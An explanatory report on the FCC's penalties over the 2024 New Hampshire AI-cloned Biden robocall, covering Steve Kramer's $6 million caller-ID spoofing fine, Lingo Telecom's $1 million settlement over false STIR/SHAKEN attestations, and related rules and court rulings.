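# FCC penalties over the 2024 New Hampshire Biden robocall: Steve Kramer's $6 million fine and Lingo Telecom's $1 million settlement

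## The robocall and the FCC's power to fine

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received an automated phone call, or robocall, in what sounded like the voice of President Joe Biden. The voice told them to save their vote for the general election in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the recording from an acquaintance with voice-cloning software and arranged for the calls to display the phone number of a local Democrat who knew nothing about them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, later fined Kramer $6 million over the false number. Lingo Telecom, a phone company that had vouched for the number, settled with the agency for $1 million.

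Both penalties concern the phone number that appeared on voters' screens, not the voice cloning itself. How caller ID works therefore matters to the case at least as much as the AI does.

### From the script to the calls

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against Kramer gives the fullest account of the weekend. The agency compiled it from emails, text messages, company records and a recorded interview that Kramer gave investigators on 29 February.

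On Friday 19 January, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a firm that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to make about 25,000 robocalls on Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to the acquaintance, a New Orleans magician who was familiar with AI tools. Kramer had written the script and included "malarkey", which he considered Biden's signature catchphrase. The magician turned it into audio with software from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech, and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 for the work.

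The script began with a complaint that Republicans were luring Democratic and nonpartisan voters into their own primary. The central line followed: "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." A voter who took this literally would have wrongly concluded that voting on Tuesday would prevent them from voting in November.

Kramer also needed a number to display on caller ID. He wanted a New Hampshire area code because, he told investigators, people there are more likely to answer a call from their own state. He also wanted the number to belong to someone in the campaign to write in Biden's name on the primary ballot. In Federal Election Commission filings, he found Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party and the treasurer of a political committee behind that campaign. The calls, which discouraged people from casting those write-in votes, therefore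 seemed to come from someone who was working to turn them out.

Kramer told Voice Broadcasting to start the calls at 6:15 on Sunday evening and to play them both to people who picked up and to answering machines. With his permission, the firm added a closing sentence telling recipients to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. The first confused voter reached Sullivan at about 6:17. The last robocall went out at 7:12, and by about 8:00 Sullivan, who was out at dinner, had received calls from ten more unfamiliar numbers. Sullivan called one back, and the woman who answered said that "President Biden" had been on the line.

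On Monday morning Sullivan reported the calls to the state attorney general. The attorney general opened an investigation the same day, as the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) records. Meanwhile, Kramer texted the magician a link to a news story about the calls, with the comment "shhhhhhh". The primary took place on Tuesday 23 January.

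The FCC adopted Life Corporation's count of 9,581 calls, but other counts differ. Voice Broadcasting had used Life's equipment. Kramer remembered sending the message to 5,000 people. Lingo's call records, which it gave the FCC in March, showed 3,978 calls. On 15 May, eight days before the agency voted to propose a fine, Lingo reported that it had signed 13,235 calls from Life with Sullivan's number on them, more than Life's total for the whole campaign. In its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) against Lingo, the FCC left the new figure out of its calculation, explaining that it had had no chance to check it.

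### How investigators traced the calls

Kramer's calls passed through several companies before reaching voters. Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which sent the calls through the equipment of Life, a Texas company under the same ownership and control. Life handed the calls to Lingo, its carrier of 16 years. Lingo was the originating provider, the first phone company in a call's path and the one that puts it onto the public network. The calls then travelled, through any carriers in between, to the company that served each voter. Because Lingo's customer was Life rather than Kramer, the hard question in Lingo's case is how far down such a chain a carrier has to look.

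Kramer wrongly told the magician that nobody could trace the call because it was "spoofed", meaning that it showed a number other than the caller's own. Spoofing changes the number the recipient sees, but each phone company still knows which company handed it the call. In a traceback, an investigator asks the recipient's phone company where the call came from, then asks the company it names the same question, and so on until the trail reaches the source. In the United States, the Industry Traceback Group, which belongs to the trade association USTelecom, does this work under a federal mandate.

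In New Hampshire, the call-monitoring services YouMail and Nomorobo helped identify the robocalls, and the attorney general's election lawyers then asked the group for tracebacks. These led to Lingo and Life, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). Life identified Kramer as the client in a subpoena response that the FCC dates to 7 February. The public learned this on 23 February, when the magician told NBC News his story. Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

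Traceback depends on carriers responding to requests. Under a 2023 FCC rule, *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, every domestic provider must respond to a traceback request within 24 hours. TCPAWorld's *LIFE SUPPORT* (2026), a law blog post, describes SK Teleco as the first company to face a possible shutdown for ignoring such requests, which happened only in April 2026. Lingo cooperated, which helped speed up the New Hampshire inquiry.

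### The letter of 6 February

Sixteen days after the calls, the FCC's Enforcement Bureau sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter that threatened disconnection in stages but imposed no fine. tlp.law's *FCC Releases Public Notice on Robocall-Related Permissible Blocking of Lingo Telecom* (2024) describes those stages. Lingo had to investigate the calls, block them and any substantially similar traffic unless it could explain why they were legal, and report back within 14 days.

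On the same day, the bureau told all other US voice providers that they could choose to refuse Lingo's calls without legal liability if Lingo failed to curb its illegal traffic within 48 hours, or failed within 14 days to adopt effective measures against customers who would use its network for illegal calls. If Lingo still did not comply, the bureau could order all downstream providers to block everything Lingo sent. Gizmodo quoted a passage of the letter that warned of permanent blocking.

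This is a more serious threat to a phone company than most fines, because a carrier has very little to sell if other providers won't accept its calls. The FCC has carried it out against other companies. On 2 September 2026, the FCC (2026) ordered US providers to block all calls from 14 companies that had broken its robocall rules, and gave the providers two days to begin. Lingo had already suspended Life's service when it learned of the investigation. It answered the bureau on 7 and 20 February, and the dispute then turned to whether Lingo should pay a penalty for what it had already done.

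### Spoofing and the STIR/SHAKEN signature

The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, the statute behind Kramer's fine, forbids spoofing, or displaying a false caller ID, only when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. A doctor calling a patient from a mobile phone, for example, may display the office number. The rule is aimed at callers and does little for the person receiving the call or the phone company that must instantly decide whether to trust the number.

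STIR/SHAKEN, the industry's technical answer to that problem, is a set of standards under which phone companies digitally sign a call's caller ID information. The TRACED Act of 2019 and the FCC's rules under it required providers to have the system running on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, with some exceptions that did not cover Lingo.

A customer first sends its phone company, the originating provider, a call and the number to display. The provider chooses one of three "attestation" levels based on what it knows about the customer and the number. It signs this information with a private cryptographic key and puts the result in the "Identity" header, a field in the message that sets up an internet call. The header travels with the call, through any intermediate companies, to the recipient's provider. That provider uses the matching public key to check whether anyone has tampered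 with the information on the way. It then uses the attestation level, along with other data, to decide whether to put the call through, block it or flag it as suspicious.

Signatures would be worthless if anybody could issue them, so each provider needs a digital certificate that confirms its identity and its authority to sign. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, sets the policies for getting and keeping one.

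The three levels differ in how much the signing company vouches for:

| Level | What the provider asserts |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call onto the network, it has a direct authenticated relationship with the customer and can identify it, and it has established a verified association between the customer and the number |
| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but it has not verified the customer's link to the number |
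| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with whoever started the call, as with calls that arrive from abroad |

An A differs from a B only in that the provider also vouches for the customer's right to use the number. A provider can most easily justify an A when it assigned the number to the customer itself. The technical standard also allows an A for numbers from other companies if the provider has established, for instance through a business agreement, that the customer may use them. Lingo gave an A to all 3,978 calls in its March records, relying on a form in which Life had promised to do the checking.

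The cryptographic signature proves that Lingo signed the call and that nobody altered the signature, but not that Lingo had good grounds for the A. A carrier further along has no practical way to tell an A based on real checks from one based on a ticked box. The FCC's complaint was that the false A made the calls less likely to be blocked or flagged. That seems right, though a B would not have stopped the calls by itself, because the receiving company also considers other factors.

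### From a proposed fine to an order

The FCC's power to fine comes from section 503(b) of the Communications Act, where a fine is called a "forfeiture". The Enforcement Bureau investigates first and can subpoena records, as it did with Kramer, Life and Lingo. The agency must ordinarily send a formal warning, called a "citation", before it can fine a person who holds no FCC licence or other authorisation. This requirement did not protect Kramer, because Congress dropped it for spoofing, or Lingo, because it held FCC authorisations.

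The next step is a notice of apparent liability, which formally proposes a fine. The commissioners themselves voted on the notice in both cases. A notice contains only allegations, as the FCC (2024) pointed out when it announced Kramer's, and the agency may later impose a smaller fine than the notice proposes but not a larger one. Lingo's notice gave the company 30 days to pay or to argue in writing for a reduction or cancellation. Anyone who claims to be unable to pay must provide three years of tax returns or financial statements, or other reliable proof.

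The next step depends a good deal on how the accused responds. Kramer confirmed by email that he had received his notice but never offered a defence. The Commission then issued a forfeiture order, which makes a proposed fine final, for the full amount. Lingo negotiated a consent decree, a settlement that combines a payment with compliance duties and has the same force as any other FCC order. The bureau chief can sign a consent decree without a vote of the commissioners, as the chief did in the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024).

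FCC decisions often carry two dates, one for adoption and one for release. Kramer's 30 days to pay ran from the release of his order, four days after its adoption, so they ended on 30 October 2024.

| Date in 2024 | Kramer | Lingo Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Voice Broadcasting places the calls on his instructions | Lingo signs calls from Life with A-level attestations |
| 6 February | | Enforcement Bureau sends the cease-and-desist letter |
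| 29 February | Investigators interview Kramer | |
| 13 March | | Bureau subpoenas Lingo's records |
| 23 May | FCC adopts a notice proposing $6 million; New Hampshire announces a separate criminal indictment | FCC adopts a notice proposing $2 million |
| 24 May | FCC releases the notice | |
| 28 May | | FCC releases the notice |
| 21 August | | Bureau adopts and releases the $1 million consent decree |
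| 26 September | FCC adopts the $6 million forfeiture order | |
| 30 September | FCC releases the order | |

On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the FCC may issue forfeiture orders without a jury, in a case described in the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The FCC won because, in the Court's view, these orders state the agency's position in a dispute but do not conclusively resolve it, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reported. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains that an obligation to pay takes effect only after a trial de novo, a fresh trial before a jury that owes the agency's findings no deference. Kramer's $6 million order is therefore final only within the FCC. Lingo, however, accepted the $1 million as a debt to the government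 in its decree and gave up its right to such a trial.

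## Why the FCC fined Kramer $6 million

Kramer offered the FCC no defence, but much of the evidence against him comes from what he said in emails, an interview with investigators and a podcast appearance.

Under the Truth in Caller ID Act, the FCC had to show that Kramer knowingly caused a caller ID service to transmit misleading or inaccurate information, and that he had at least one of the three intentions named in the Act. It found that he had two of them, the intent to defraud and the intent to cause harm.

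### The false number

Kramer did not dial anyone himself, but the FCC's rule covers people who cause false caller ID "directly, or indirectly", and Voice Broadcasting had acted on his detailed instructions. When investigators asked him to confirm that he had supplied Sullivan's number, he called it "a deliberate move by me", which is strong evidence that he acted knowingly.

For a violation, the caller ID had to be inaccurate or misleading, and the FCC found it was both. It was inaccurate because it showed Sullivan's number when Kramer was behind the calls. It was misleading because recipients saw a New Hampshire area code and a number connected with a well-known local Democrat.

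The FCC probably gave too much weight to Sullivan's prominence. Her phone company billed the line to her spouse, so caller ID showed the spouse's name, which many voters would not have connected with her. That made the deception somewhat less persuasive, but the number was still false.

### Intent to defraud

In common-law fraud, the judge-made rule under which a deceived person can sue, a plaintiff must prove five things:

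1. The defendant made a false representation.
2. It concerned a material fact, meaning one that matters to the decision at hand.
3. The defendant knew it was false.
4. The defendant intended to deceive.
5. Someone acted in reliance on it.

In a spoofing case the FCC must prove everything on this list except reliance, as it had held in earlier cases. This is because the Act bans false caller ID sent "with the intent to defraud", so a caller who sends it with that intent breaks the law whether or not anyone believes the call. Private fraud suits require reliance because they compensate victims for losses, and someone who saw through the lie has usually lost nothing.

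This made the New Hampshire case much easier to prove. The FCC did not have to establish reliance, which would have required finding voters who stayed at home on 23 January and showing that they did so because of the call.

The FCC identified three falsehoods in the calls: that Biden had recorded the message, that people could not vote in both the primary and the November election, and that calling Sullivan would get them off the list. The claim about November is the most open to argument, because the script never states it outright. The FCC's reading of "save your vote" is more natural, especially for a listener who believes the president is speaking, but a defender could call the phrase mere campaign rhetoric, like the nearby line that voting on Tuesday would help Republicans. The FCC would still have a case without this claim, because the other two were plainly false.

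Kramer also knew that they were false. He commissioned the voice himself and knew that Sullivan had nothing to do with his call list. By his own account he had worked on campaigns in 38 states, so he can hardly have believed that voting in a primary uses up a person's vote for November. The FCC inferred his intent to deceive from the effort he put into making the call convincing, including the word "malarkey" in the script and the choice of number.

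### Intent to cause harm

The FCC found that Kramer intended to harm voters by persuading them not to vote, and to harm Sullivan by causing many confused strangers to call her. The agency had long treated unwanted callbacks to the real holder of a spoofed number as a harm under the Act.

Kramer's interview supports the finding about Sullivan. He told investigators that automated calls always bring responses, including complaints, and that he usually asked campaigns for a line that would not get tied up. He had picked Sullivan partly for her media contacts and used her number because he knew she "would blow it up", apparently meaning she would make the calls a public issue.

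### Kramer's claim that he was giving a warning

Kramer said he wanted to provoke regulation of AI. On the podcast, he compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to expose its flaws, and argued that the rules would never have changed without him. He also denied acting for anyone else. He had worked to get Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden for the nomination, on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, but he said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls. The FCC did not find otherwise.

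Some of the evidence fits Kramer's story. Someone who wanted a scandal would have reason to choose a victim who knows reporters, and the FCC issued a ruling on AI voices 18 days after the calls.

Kramer's conduct after the calls does not fit well with his claim that they were a demonstration. Someone running a demonstration has to explain it afterward, preferably before anyone votes on the strength of the false message. Kramer instead told the magician to keep quiet and, by the magician's account, asked him to delete their emails. He came forward five weeks after the calls, and only once the magician had gone public. Sullivan, not Kramer, spent the rest of Sunday evening and all of Monday trying to correct the misinformation. Kramer's airport comparison does not help him much either, because the intruder in it works for a security agency, and nobody had asked Kramer to test anything.

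Even if Kramer's story is true, it mostly explains his motive, while liability under the Act depends on intent. The warning depended on voters believing the call, so he had to intend to deceive them. He chose Sullivan because she would complain loudly, and in doing so he also chose to fill her phone with strangers' calls. His best argument would have been that he wanted headlines and did not care whether anyone stayed at home, which would at least have challenged the finding that he meant to deprive people of their vote. But he never made this argument to the FCC, and it is hard to reconcile with an order for about 25,000 calls to likely Democratic voters.

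### How the FCC calculated the fine

The FCC began with $1,000 per spoofed call, its usual base amount in mass-spoofing cases. It doubled this because Kramer's conduct was intentional and egregious and had caused substantial harm. It then multiplied the result by 3,000, the number of calls that its staff had individually checked for Sullivan's number:

$1,000 × 2 × 3,000 = $6,000,000

The FCC could have proposed a far larger fine, because the legal maximum at the time was $14,067 per call and Kramer was responsible for 9,581 calls.

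| Calls counted | Amount per call | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 verified calls | $1,000 (base amount) | $3,000,000 |
| 3,000 verified calls | $2,000 (the FCC's calculation) | $6,000,000 |
| All 9,581 calls | $2,000 | $19,162,000 |
| 3,000 verified calls | $14,067 (legal maximum) | $42,201,000 |
| All 9,581 calls | $14,067 | $134,775,927 |

Spread over every call, the fine comes to about $626 each, less than a twentieth of the maximum.

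The FCC defended its use of a sample by saying that checking every call can take a long time and that a fine based on some of them may already be large enough to punish and deter. The argument about time is weak here, because Life had confirmed that all 9,581 calls went out on one evening with the same number. The agency in effect set the size of the fine when it decided how many calls to verify, and it did not explain why it stopped at 3,000.

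The total is also lower than the FCC's earlier fines for illegal telemarketing with spoofed numbers and prerecorded or artificial voices, which ranged from $10 million to $225 million according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024).

### What part the cloned voice played

The FCC (2024) proposed the fine for "apparent spoofing violations", although its press release opened with the deepfake. A spoofing violation does not depend on the content of the call, so the false number would have been just as illegal if Kramer had hired a human impressionist to read the same script.

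The FCC treated the AI-generated voice as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive, and named the misuse of AI among its reasons for a heavier penalty. It did not say how much of the $3 million increase was due to AI.

A different statute, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991, restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Callers generally need a person's prior consent before making such a call to a mobile phone. On 8 February 2024 the FCC unanimously adopted a declaratory ruling (a formal statement of how existing law applies) confirming that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA. The ruling took effect at once because it created no new rules, according to *FCC: AI-Generated Robocalls Illegal Under the TCPA* (2024), a client note from the law firm Cooley. The ruling did not mention the New Hampshire calls, but Commissioner Geoffrey Starks discussed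 them in a separate statement.

The agency nevertheless accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of violating the TCPA, as Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes. The fact that the ruling came after the calls does little to explain this, because the FCC regarded the ruling as a clarification of existing law. Kramer's message was also prerecorded, so the TCPA's voice restrictions would have applied whatever voice he used.

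Political callers can also be fined under the TCPA. Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman were behind 2020 robocalls falsely warning voters in majority-Black areas that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. They were fined about $5.1 million under the TCPA, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), an Associated Press story.

The FCC never explained why it pursued Kramer for spoofing rather than under the TCPA, but the spoofing case was probably simpler. Noncommercial prerecorded calls to home landlines have been exempt from the consent requirement, under certain conditions, since 1992, as The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) describes. The agency would therefore have had to separate mobile numbers from landlines and address consent in a TCPA case. A spoofing case required proof of the number shown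 on caller ID and of Kramer's intent, and he had talked about both at length.

### If Kramer had shown his own number

If Kramer had displayed his own number, the caller ID would have been accurate and the $6 million fine would have had no legal basis, even with the same imitation of Biden. Political robocalls are not illegal in themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* lists political messages and medical appointment reminders among the lawful uses of robocalls.

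The FCC would then have had to rely on the TCPA and its rules. Calls to mobile phones without consent would still have been illegal. Another rule requires artificial or prerecorded messages to identify the caller, and a fake Biden message would presumably have broken it. The FCC's case would have been weaker for calls to landlines because of the exemption. For this reason, Cooley doubted that the February ruling would stop people from cloning voices in political campaigns.

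Kramer would have had little reason to make a fake Biden call from his own number, however. The FCC argued that he probably realised it would not have the effect he wanted. It would also have led investigators straight to him. The spoofing ban therefore somewhat discourages voice cloning, but only when callers also want to hide their identity.

### The 2026 request to loosen the rules

On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to drop the consent requirement for noncommercial political calls to mobile phones, including calls with AI-generated voices. The waiver would cover political callers in general, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). The group proposed the conditions that already apply to landlines: at most three calls from one caller in 30 days, an automated way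 to opt out and a do-not-call list, according to The Dispute Index.

Its president, David McIntosh, argued that the FCC should treat political speech at least as well as calls about package deliveries, ABC News reported. The group also wanted to reach voters in more languages. Commissioner Anna Gomez opposed the request and predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that unwanted political calls to mobile phones are at least as disruptive as other unwanted calls.

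The comparison with deliveries seems weak because people who get a delivery call have usually ordered something. The free-speech argument is more serious, but it does not justify letting a campaign use a cloned voice without making clear who is calling.

The FCC had not announced a decision when EPIC published its objections on 30 October, and news coverage into November reported none. The agency did change other TCPA rules that autumn, covering fraud alerts from banks and how people opt out of informational calls, according to *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

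Granting the request would not legalise what Kramer did, because the ban on spoofing is in a separate provision. But a caller who used a cloned voice without spoofing the number would no longer need consent to call mobile phones, though they would still have to say who was calling.

### Why the acquittal did not cancel the fine

In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 state charges, 11 of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. He did not deny arranging the calls. He argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, which the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned, was only a straw poll. He also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because Biden was not on the ballot and, as the transcript confirms, the recording never included Biden's name.

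Neither argument is a defense to the spoofing charge. The Truth in Caller ID Act applies to a false number on any call, whether or not an election is under way or the person imitated is a candidate. The unwanted callbacks Sullivan received would count as harm even if the primary had been a straw poll. Kramer's claim that he was warning about AI is relevant to both cases, but jurors do not explain an acquittal, so the verdict does not show that they believed him.

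The standard of proof also differed. State prosecutors had to prove every element of each crime beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas a civil penalty requires only that the violation be more likely than not, so a jury can reasonably acquit on evidence that would be enough for a fine. The Supreme Court has accepted since *Helvering v. Mitchell* (1938) that an acquittal does not prevent the government from seeking a civil penalty for the same conduct. Kramer's case also involved two different governments, since New Hampshire prosecuted him and the FCC, a federal agency, fined him.

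The verdict therefore left the FCC's order in place. Kramer has refused to pay, and if the federal government sues to collect, he can still tell a jury that he meant the calls as a warning. The jury would have to decide whether he intended to defraud or cause harm when he made Sullivan's number appear as the caller ID.

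## Lingo Telecom's settlement and the liability of phone carriers

The FCC alleged that Lingo had given its highest level of caller ID attestation to a number it had never checked. Nobody accused the company of wanting to deceive voters. Lingo did not dispute the basic facts, only whether any rule had required it to do more.

### Why Lingo gave the calls an A

Lingo gave the FCC two different explanations for the A-level attestations on Life's calls. On 20 February 2024, its lawyers wrote that the switch handling the calls had "inadvertently signed" them with those attestations, which sounded like a technical fault. Five weeks later, in response to a subpoena, Lingo described a policy. Some customers bought a connection that let them display numbers from other carriers, and Lingo gave their calls A-level attestations if the customer certified that it would identify its own clients and had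 a verified association with the numbers used.

Life had signed such a certification on 2 July 2021, two days after the deadline for implementing STIR/SHAKEN. Lingo had drafted the certification, a one-page form with a box to tick. It covered any outside numbers Life might use, so it applied when Life used Sullivan's number two and a half years later.

In its notice, the FCC said it was unclear which explanation was accurate. The consent decree largely settles the question, because the facts Lingo admitted in it describe the policy and do not mention a switch error. Those facts also include Lingo's past research on Life and 16 years of Life's traffic as further reasons for trusting the company. These were decent reasons to believe Life was a real business, but they had no bearing on who was entitled to use Sullivan's number.

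The Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force (2023), a group of state attorneys general, had also warned Lingo in a letter on 3 November 2023, eleven weeks before the New Hampshire robocalls. The letter concerned suspicious calls that Lingo had transmitted since August 2022, about 34% of which carried an A-level attestation. The FCC did not use the letter in its notice, but the letter makes it harder to believe that Lingo had no reason to doubt its signing practices.

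### How the FCC reached $2 million

The FCC accused Lingo of breaking a rule that requires providers to "fully implement" STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC (2024) described the action as the first of its kind, so it had no standard fine to start from. It borrowed the $1,000 base amount from its spoofing cases, on the reasoning that a false A adds to the harm spoofing does. Staff had verified 2,000 of the 3,978 calls in Lingo's March records, and the agency adjusted the amount neither up nor down:

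$1,000 × 2,000 = $2,000,000

At the same rate, the fine would have been nearly $4 million for all 3,978 calls and more than $13 million for the 13,235 calls that Lingo disclosed too late for the FCC to check. The legal maximum was $24,496 per violation, or about $49 million for the verified calls alone.

Lingo faced no penalty for the late disclosure because the Enforcement Bureau agreed in the settlement not to open a new case over the same matters using facts it already had, unless new material evidence emerged.

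### What Lingo agreed to

Lingo settled for half the proposed amount. It admitted, only for the purposes of the decree and FCC civil enforcement, that two paragraphs describing its conduct were accurate, but it did not admit to breaking the rule. Because the case settled, the FCC never issued a final decision on whether the one-page form was a violation.

The most important term of the FCC decree allows Lingo to give a call an A-level attestation only if Lingo itself provided the displayed number to the caller. This is stricter than the industry standard, which allows other kinds of proof. It would have ruled out an A-level attestation for Kramer's calls.

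The decree also requires detailed customer checks. A business that buys the type of connection Life used must supply its legal name, place of formation, address and phone number, along with supporting records and recent proof that it is in good standing. Lingo must find out what the business does and confirm that it has no final ruling against it for breaking robocall laws. Before carrying calls for another phone company, Lingo must confirm that the company has answered traceback requests on time for the past year. Lingo may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency as payment for calls.

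Life would probably have passed most of these checks. They are good at exposing shell companies and customers with false names, but Kramer's calls came through an established business that Lingo had known for years. The limit on A-level attestations is much more relevant to the New Hampshire calls.

Lingo also had to appoint a senior compliance officer and train its staff. It must report any breach within 15 days of discovering it and file regular compliance reports. These duties last 36 months, until 21 August 2027, and the FCC may add 12 months for each breach. After that, Lingo will have to follow only the general rules, and the commissioners disagreed about what those rules require.

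### The dispute over rulemaking through enforcement

Commissioners Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington voted for the notice against Lingo but wrote separately to explain their doubts. Carr warned against "rulemaking through enforcement", meaning using a penalty case to create duties that existing rules do not contain. An agency normally creates such duties by publishing a proposal and inviting comments, so companies know what to do before they face a fine. Carr said he would keep an open mind until he had seen Lingo's response.

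Simington was more critical. He thought Lingo had "probably complied with industry standards", lax as they were, because the FCC had left the details to an industry group and never required anything stricter. He asked whether every carrier now had to replace its customer contracts, and what the new ones should say. He accepted that an urgent case might justify this kind of enforcement, but wanted the FCC to start writing clear standards immediately afterward.

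The majority answered that the duty already existed. The FCC's rules require providers to follow the industry standard, which requires a "verified association" between customer and number. The majority held that a provider needs some evidence about the number, and that a blanket form leaves all the verification to the customer. It also cited guidance from the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority that lists giving an illegally spoofed call an A-level attestation as improper.

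The majority's reading of "verified" is better, because a general promise from 2021 cannot verify a number that Kramer picked out of campaign filings in 2024. The guidance is less helpful. Read literally, it means that every A-level attestation on an illegally spoofed call is improper, however carefully the provider checked, so it does not specify which checks are enough.

### What the FCC has done since

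Almost two years after Simington asked for clear standards, the FCC, by then chaired by Carr, proposed rules on attestation. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), which the commissioners adopted on 20 May 2026, would write the three attestation levels into the FCC's rules and specify how a provider may justify an A. A provider could do so by having assigned the number to the customer or by relying on a "delegate certificate", a digital credential issued by the company that assigned the number to show that the customer may use it. A general promise to use only verified numbers would not be enough, and the FCC gave Lingo's form as its example.

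The same document supports Simington's complaint about fair warning. The FCC acknowledged that under the industry standard, "service provider policy" determines what gives a customer a legitimate right to a number. It said the primary cause of improper attestations was a lack of specificity about permissible practices, although it later called dishonest providers the "main driver". Lingo could reasonably have used this uncertainty to argue for a smaller fine, but it is a weaker reason for no fine, given how little the company did to check.

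Three weeks earlier the agency had proposed tougher know-your-customer rules, using Lingo's decree as a model. The existing rule requires originating providers to know their customers but doesn't specify how to check them. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asks whether providers should have to collect every customer's name, physical address, government-issued identification number and a second phone number. High-volume callers might also have to state how they intend to use the service. The proposed base fine is $2,500 per call, two and a half times the rate in Lingo's case. The final deadline for comments was 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *FCC sets comment deadlines in the expanded Know Your Customer rulemaking proceeding* (2026).

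Under a related rule in force since 18 September 2025, a provider may hire another company to do the technical work of signing calls, but it must choose the attestation level itself and use its own certificate (FCC, 2025). The rule does not address promises from customers. A further proposal, the FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Robocalls* (2025), would have consumers' phone companies show them a verified caller name or other identifying information.

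Neither 2026 proposal appears to have become a final rule by early December, so the FCC's rules still do not expressly forbid the kind of form that cost Lingo $1 million, though carriers have had notice of the agency's view.

### Does it make sense to hold carriers liable?

Loyaan Egal, the head of the Enforcement Bureau, called communications providers "the first line of defense" when the settlement came out, as CyberScoop's *Telecom behind AI-powered Biden robocall agrees to $1 million FCC fine* reported. The argument behind that phrase depends on four claims:

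1. Calls have to pass through an originating provider.
2. The provider can check the number.
3. A penalty will change how it behaves.
4. Honest attestations will lead other companies to block calls or warn people about them.

The claim about originating providers is true of any call that enters the public phone network. This makes carriers a practical target, since they are easier to find than anonymous callers and need the FCC's permission to operate. But strict rules for Lingo alone would mostly send dishonest customers to other carriers. More than 1,900 providers participated in the signing system in 2025, according to the governance authority's annual report (STI-GA, 2026), and a review that year led to only a few removals.

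A provider can easily check a number it assigned itself. The FCC describes a "knowledge gap" when a different company assigned the number, or when the provider's customer is a reseller rather than the actual caller. Lingo had similar problems in both respects, because Sullivan's number came from another company and Kramer was a client of a sister firm of Lingo's customer.

This is a weaker excuse than it seems, because a provider that cannot check a number can give the call a B-level attestation. Lingo could have signed calls honestly without investigating Sullivan's phone line by not vouching for numbers it knew nothing about, which is reasonable to demand of any carrier.

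The evidence on carriers' behaviour is mixed. Lingo told the FCC that it would review its attestations every quarter, and the decree then imposed stricter limits. But false or undeserved A-level attestations remain common across the industry. According to Numeracle, a caller-identity company cited by the FCC, 48% of illegal calls carried an A, as did 93.4% of robocall traffic from the most prolific robocall signers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B.

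Smaller carriers seem to be a particular problem. Transaction Network Services (TNS), a call-analytics company, reported that in the first half of 2025 carriers outside the top tier gave A-level attestations to 57% of their calls from invalid numbers, compared with about 8% at certain top-tier carriers. These figures show that a very large problem remained after Lingo's penalty, but they can't show whether the penalty reduced it, because none of them compares the periods before and after.

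The claim that honest attestations lead to blocking or warnings is the weakest of the four, because many signatures never reach the company that has to use them. In August 2025, only 38.4% of calls arrived with their authentication information intact, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2025*. TransNexus has an interest in the subject because it sells call-authentication software, but other data also show large gaps. TNS (2026) found that the seven largest US carriers signed about 85% of their inter-carrier traffic, while other carriers signed around 20%. The gaps exist partly because STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks. The trade associations INCOMPAS and CCA (2025) told the FCC that older links in the phone system undermine it.

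Even when a call arrives with a B-level attestation, the rating is a weak warning because many legitimate calls carry it too. Blocking every call with a B would cut off many legitimate callers, so most of Kramer's calls would probably still have gone through with a B.

The FCC wrote in its notice that proper customer checks would likely have uncovered the hoax and prevented its consequences. That could be right if Lingo had asked Life for evidence about Sullivan's number and refused the calls when Life had none. But the violation in the notice was Lingo's false A-level attestation, which Lingo could have avoided by giving the calls a B and sending them anyway. Liability for false attestations is a good way to make carriers label calls accurately, but to stop a deepfake call, the FCC would need to require carriers to check suspicious traffic and refuse it.

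### Deepfakes that attestation rules do not reach

An accurate signature can also help a dishonest caller. If Lingo had assigned Kramer a New Hampshire number and he had displayed it, Lingo could have correctly given the calls an A-level attestation, even under the consent decree, despite the fake voice.

The FCC has tried to make genuine numbers harder for robocallers to get. In December 2025 it extended its robocall certification requirements to internet phone companies that already had direct access to numbers, because callers were using these companies to get around its other protections (FCC, 2025). On 19 November 2026 it barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). These measures may hinder large scam operations, but an American political consultant with a real name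 and address could still get a number.

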